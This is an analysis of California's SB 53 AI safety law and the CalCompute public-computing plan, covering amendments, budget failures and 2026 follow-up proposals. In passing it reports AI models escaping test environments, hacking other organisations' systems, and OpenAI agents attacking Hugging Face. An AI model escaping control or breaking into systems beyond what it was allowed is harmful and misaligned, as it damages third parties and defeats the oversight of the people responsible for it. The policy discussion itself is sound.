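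When Newsom signed the bill, Olle's statement in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) was mostly about CalCompute. She covered the safety rules in half a sentence, calling them "common-sense transparency and safety standards."

### Did the bill have to be so weak?

The day after the signing, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) later criticised the late changes to who qualifies for protection.

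The second criticism is serious. The March version protected every employee of a covered developer, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. The final law protects only employees who work on risk. A programmer on another team who notices a danger can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law covers reports of illegal conduct, so the programmer may have no protection if the danger involves nothing illegal. The co-sponsors had set out to close this gap.

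SB 1047 was stronger than SB 53, but Newsom vetoed it even after Wiener softened it in August 2024. A bill that followed the advice of Newsom's own experts would be harder for him to reject, and the support of a leading AI company must have helped. This is a good reason, despite the critics' objections, for moving from SB 1047's duty of care to a duty of transparency.

It is a weaker reason for the September cuts. Newsom had not complained about audits in his veto message, his experts favoured independent evaluation, and the audits would not have started until 2030. The cuts also did not win over the trade groups, although the committee noted that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.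 California's legislature had also passed a tougher bill earlier, but Newsom had vetoed it. Nobody outside the negotiations can say which of the cuts his signature on SB 53 depended on.

### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and its limits became obvious within months, when models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that the law had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake.

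The definition of an incident partly explains the gap. A model that breaks into another organisation's computers, but hurts nobody and does not deceive its developer, may fit none of the four categories. The July 2025 version might have covered more of these cases, because it counted any loss of control that caused injury, property damage or financial loss. One of the September cuts narrowed the definition.

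Newsom responded on 18 September 2026 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). In it, he praised SB 53 but cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. He convened experts to recommend stronger laws and asked how the state could ensure that dangerous models could be shut down. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) noted that this "kill switch" came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

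He had also just signed two laws on independent checks, CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up certification for organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The laws began to build the auditing industry that legislators had thought too immature in 2025.

The most detailed study of SB 53 so far is more favourable. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues call the law "a critical first step". They argue that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait, and that making companies disclose evidence helps prepare for better rules later. They also say California needs stronger independent evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that can automate AI research.

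The study is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, so it cannot show whether SB 53 has made any model safer. It is also not neutral. Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, had led the working group whose approach the law follows, and has since joined Anthropic. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms the study's point about influence, listing New York and Illinois alongside California as states that have enacted frontier AI laws with similar rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

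The year's events only partly supported the theory of gathering evidence first. Evidence did change Newsom's mind, but at least some of it came from incidents that SB 53 did not require anyone to report. OES's first yearly summary, which might show what companies have reported under the law, was not due until 2027.

On 18 November, GovOps published the proposals Newsom had ordered. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards itself, and independent organisations would check models during training, development and release. Companies would have to report more incidents and have a verified plan for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs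 its own successor without human input.

These proposals would bring back much of what legislators removed in 2025, and in some ways they go further than SB 1047. They would also address the trade groups' complaint about small companies. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of reactions, the auditing nonprofit AVERI welcomed a recommendation to classify companies that spend heavily on AI research as large developers, whatever their revenue. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said the report took "the challenge of the moment seriously". No response from Olle or ESCAA to the order or the report had been found by early December, although they may have made one.

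None of this was law yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for newly drafted bills, which he thought could pass within a few months. He wanted a special session, which would let new laws take effect immediately. But the new legislature would not be sworn in until 7 December, so the decision on whether to call one was likely to fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra had promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

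## CalCompute: the case for public computing and what became of it

CalCompute stayed in SB 1047 and SB 53 through every round of amendments. But more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, it was still only an idea, and the state had not appointed the people who were supposed to plan it.

### Olle's argument

Olle argues that whoever owns the compute decides which models exist and what researchers can study, so a publicly owned cluster would let people with other aims build AI too. Two days after Wiener introduced SB 1047, she told ABC 10 Sacramento that "corporate concentration really drives what we're seeing in the world" in innovation and research (*State lawmaker proposes publicly owned 'CalCompute' for AI innovation*, 2024).

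Universities have far less computing power than the big technology companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53 quoted a 2024 Washington Post article in which Meta was aiming for 350,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole company against one research group. Russell Wald, who runs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, made a fairer one in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure*, saying that the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs and the big technology companies have hundreds of thousands. By his figures, the companies have about a thousand times as many.

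Olle's colleague Natalie Foster, the president of the Economic Security Project, claimed that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply of computing power in a January 2025 essay for CalMatters, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. The organisation's *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians* (April 2026) lists four companies with 67% of the world's cloud infrastructure. That figure covers cloud computing of every kind, so it doesn't show who owns the AI chips. Ownership of the chips is concentrated, but among more companies than Foster named, since Meta and xAI have also bought huge numbers of them.

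The Post article reported that industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academics produced three, whereas universities had led the field until 2014. Researchers told the paper that scholars were tailoring their work to commercial uses. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit EleutherAI, told Marketplace that companies may also avoid publishing research that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits. But the Post also reported that nearly 70% of people with AI doctorates now go into industry, up from 21% two decades earlier. A public cluster would not change the high salaries that, according to the paper, attract many of them.

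Foster made the fullest case for a public option, comparing compute to a highway system and CalCompute to the Postal Service and public broadband. *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, a podcast interview with Olle from 27 September 2024, calls CalCompute a "public library for compute" in its notes. The phrase is the programme's, but it suits the idea better than Foster's highway comparison because library users have to share a limited stock.

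Olle linked public computing to safety in a statement on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Until then, she said in Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), "Big Tech execs have had full control of AI", with no guardrails and no need to consider any benefit beyond their own profits. On this view, dangerous AI and monopolised AI both result from a few companies answering to nobody else. That is a reason to back both halves of the bill, but either can operate alone, and since the start of 2026 California has had the safety rules without CalCompute.

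### How much would the money buy?

The usual model for CalCompute is Empire AI, a computing centre shared by a group of universities in New York. Foster put its cost at $400 million. The April 2026 paper gives a newer figure of $500 million over ten years, from the state and philanthropists.

If an advanced AI chip costs $40,000 installed in a data centre, Empire AI's original budget of $400 million would buy 10,000 chips. Marketplace reported in October 2025 that some technology companies had hundreds of thousands of GPUs or even millions. A million chips would cost $40 billion, a hundred times Empire AI's original budget, or fifty times if the true price were half as much. Spread over ten years, $500 million is $50 million a year, which would buy 1,250 chips annually at $40,000 each and leave nothing for electricity or staff.

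According to the podcast notes, CalCompute would provide access to the compute needed "to train state of the art AI models". A chip of the kind Meta was buying in 2024 can realistically do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and nobody else could use it during that time. Newer chips are faster, but the largest companies are buying those too.

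At this scale CalCompute could not "dilute this concentrated market", although the Economic Security Project said it would when Newsom signed the bill. It would barely affect Amazon, but it would matter to academics, because 10,000 chips are dozens of times what a well-resourced university has. CalCompute's size therefore supports Olle's argument about research much better than her argument about competition.

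### Owning the machines

AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a ten-year budget has to pay for more than one set. The April 2026 paper argues against renting instead, because time on private clouds costs far more than owning the machines and federal science programmes already subsidise researchers' use of Amazon's and Google's servers. It says CalCompute should be designed to avoid becoming another such subsidy.

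Owning the machines is cheaper only if they stay busy, which a popular research cluster could probably manage. Older chips also remain useful for studying smaller models. But even a publicly owned cluster would need chips from the companies that supply everyone else, chiefly Nvidia. The paper warns that the public interest "takes a back seat to private profit" when public computing depends on corporations for hardware. By that standard, no version of CalCompute could be fully independent, but it could still usefully free researchers from the cloud companies' prices and terms. Some doubt that even this is practical. Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that the country needs new public infrastructure and will probably have to subsidise commercial providers as well.

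The April paper argues that data centres raise household bills and should pay the full cost of the power and water they need. CalCompute would itself be a data centre. It would cost more to run if it met those terms, and households would pay some of the bill if the state exempted it. A cluster of this size would add little to household bills, but the organisation's cost argument has to account for the effect.

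Someone would also have to ration the machines. Ten thousand chips split among 100 projects would give each project 100, fewer than a good university already has. Split among ten projects, they would give each 1,000, enough for much more ambitious work, but everyone else would get none. Olle's organisation wants researchers, startups, state agencies and small businesses to use CalCompute. These users want different things. A startup that did well on public machines would profit privately and might later sell itself to one of the companies Olle wants to restrain. She has not said publicly how she would choose among these users, and the law leaves the question to the planners.

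### What SB 53 enacts

The enacted section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets up a consortium within GovOps to write a "framework" for CalCompute, not to build it. GovOps must send the consortium's report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium then dissolves.

The consortium has 14 unpaid members, and the law reserves no seat for startups. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight: four from universities and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations. The Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from other groups with relevant expertise, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

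The report must survey California's existing cloud computing, estimate what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, and suggest where the money might come from. It must also recommend how to govern the cluster, choose its users, and train and employ its workforce, and describe any proposed deals with private companies. The law requires CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California (UC), but could recommend another home. If CalCompute is placed within UC, the university could accept private donations for it.

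Under the final subdivision, the whole section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it. So in September 2025, the state had a plan to write a report if the legislature funded it. Building the cluster would have required more money and another decision, even if the state had funded the report.

Olle described it differently on the day of the signing. "We have an investment in the computing power", she said, that would allow AI innovations to serve the public "for generations to come". That was wrong, because the campaign still had to win the money. Advocates often celebrate a signing as if the project were finished, but here the exaggeration did harm by hiding the work that remained. The April 2026 paper says that SB 53 "created" public infrastructure that lets agencies, researchers and small businesses use AI, but two pages later it calls for the state to "fully fund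 CalCompute's implementation".

### How the money failed to arrive

GovOps told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations in August 2025 that running the consortium and writing the report would cost $2.5 million. It expected to rely on contractors because the deadline was already tight. The committee called UC's cost of operating the cluster "unknown but potentially significant".

In April 2026, budget subcommittees in both houses considered a request from the Department of Technology for money to carry out SB 53. According to Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026), the department asked for one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants. Neither that agenda nor the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) lists anything for CalCompute among GovOps' requests.

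The state then left CalCompute out of the budget during the May review, according to Fox-Sowell's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The state could have afforded the $2.5 million that GovOps said the report would cost. California Budget Center's *First Look* (2026) reports that the governor's May revision raised expected revenue by $16.8 billion over three years, about 6,700 times that amount. The state had other needs for that money, including federal cuts worth billions of dollars, but the final budget still included hundreds of millions in new spending for public colleges and universities, according to CalMatters' *Newsom's final budget sends more than a billion dollars* (2026).

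The idea did have support. The Little Hoover Commission, which advises California on how to run its government, had also recommended a state-run AI computing centre, according to BABL AI's *California's Little Hoover Commission Recommends Transformative AI Strategies for State Government*. The most likely explanation is that few people with power over the budget cared much about CalCompute. This fits with polls on SB 1047, in which voters liked the bill's safety rules better than its public cloud.

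### The consortium that formed itself

An independent group decided to write the report anyway. It has used names including the UC CalCompute Coalition, the 2026 CalCompute Consortium and CalCompute, so it is easy to mistake for the body described in SB 53.

The UC CalCompute Coalition wrote on a web page that was online in May 2026 that the official consortium had no members and could not have any until the legislature provided money. The coalition was then looking for candidates to nominate, but it changed its plan after the May review. Daniel Romo, who directs the group, told Fox-Sowell that its members "had all the connections and network to form the consortium ourselves", and that GovOps gave them its blessing. The group includes researchers from seven California universities, and Empire AI is also taking part.

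GovOps' blessing does not make the group the statutory consortium. The group chose its own members. It has no legislative appointees, and the law does not guarantee labour organisations or public interest advocates seats on it. In an online appeal for donations, the CalCompute group says it is "not a government agency" but has "the mandate" to do this work. The law gives that mandate to a 14-member consortium, and nobody has appointed any of its members.

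The appeal asked for $10,000 to rent computing power and $3,700 for commercial language models to help with research and writing. The total, about $13,700, was roughly half of one per cent of GovOps' estimate. So even the planners of a public alternative need to buy from private companies first. But they plan to answer the right questions: when owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them, how to choose users, and how to work with companies "without recreating private lock-in".

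Romo said the report would appear by 1 January and would show which institutions have computing capacity and which need it. Legislators could use such a survey whatever its legal status. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in its register of required reports, still listed the official framework as due on the same day, 1 January, with nothing filed.

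### Compute for safety testing

GovOps revived the idea in November 2026, in the AI safety report that Newsom had ordered. Fox-Sowell reports that the report recommends establishing CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource. Independent researchers would use it to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks.

Wiener had already made this connection in April 2025, when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that CalCompute would conduct research into the safe deployment of large models. Olle had mostly talked about access and public benefit, so the proposal keeps her project but changes its main purpose. Romo supports the proposal, but said communities need some sense of control over the technology and called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of that.

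More compute does not automatically make AI safer. The notes to Olle's podcast interview include the question of whether more of it is "really what we want right now", but not her answer. People can use a public cluster to study an open model's safeguards or to remove them, and the independent group lists malicious use among the problems it has to solve. The best reply is that a public operator can vet projects, and that a few thousand chips add little to the risk from companies with a hundred times as many.

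The positive case for public compute is stronger. EleutherAI wanted to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for biological weapons. Biderman told Marketplace that the necessary experiments can't be run on commercial frontier models, so her organisation built its own from scratch. It relies on grants and donated cloud services, and public compute would let more researchers build models for this kind of work.

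Without public computing, outside investigators can end up depending on the company they are investigating, as happened in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an investigation for the evaluation group METR used AI to read more than 70,000 of the agents' messages. This took about $400,000 in OpenAI credits, which OpenAI provided free, The Next Web (2026) reported.

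CalCompute would have solved only part of that problem. The investigators read the messages with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model that nobody could run on public machines without OpenAI's consent. They could have used an open model on CalCompute, perhaps with worse results, but they would still have needed OpenAI to hand over the messages. Researchers testing a closed model likewise need a right of access to it as well as chips, and the mandatory outside checks that GovOps proposes could provide that right.

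GovOps would pay for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to the independent organisations certified under SB 813. This would spare taxpayers the expense, and CalCompute would not have to compete for money in every budget. But the surcharge might not raise much. At a rate of 10%, developers would have to spend $500 million a year on verification to produce the $50 million a year that Empire AI averages. The money would also come late, since SB 813 gives GovOps until the start of 2028 to certify those organisations. A small surcharge could pay for a modest testing facility, but probably not for the service to startups and researchers that Olle described in 2024.

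The plan would need the legislature's approval and the support of Becerra, Newsom's successor. He has promised quick action on the GovOps report, but he does not mention CalCompute in his remarks in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

California's public colleges may not wait for CalCompute. The community college system has asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). UC, SB 53's preferred home for CalCompute, is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. These plans are mainly for in-house alternatives to products such as ChatGPT, so they would do little for startups or outside safety researchers. Meanwhile, UC has announced another deal with OpenAI, following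 a contract that cost at least $10 per user per month.
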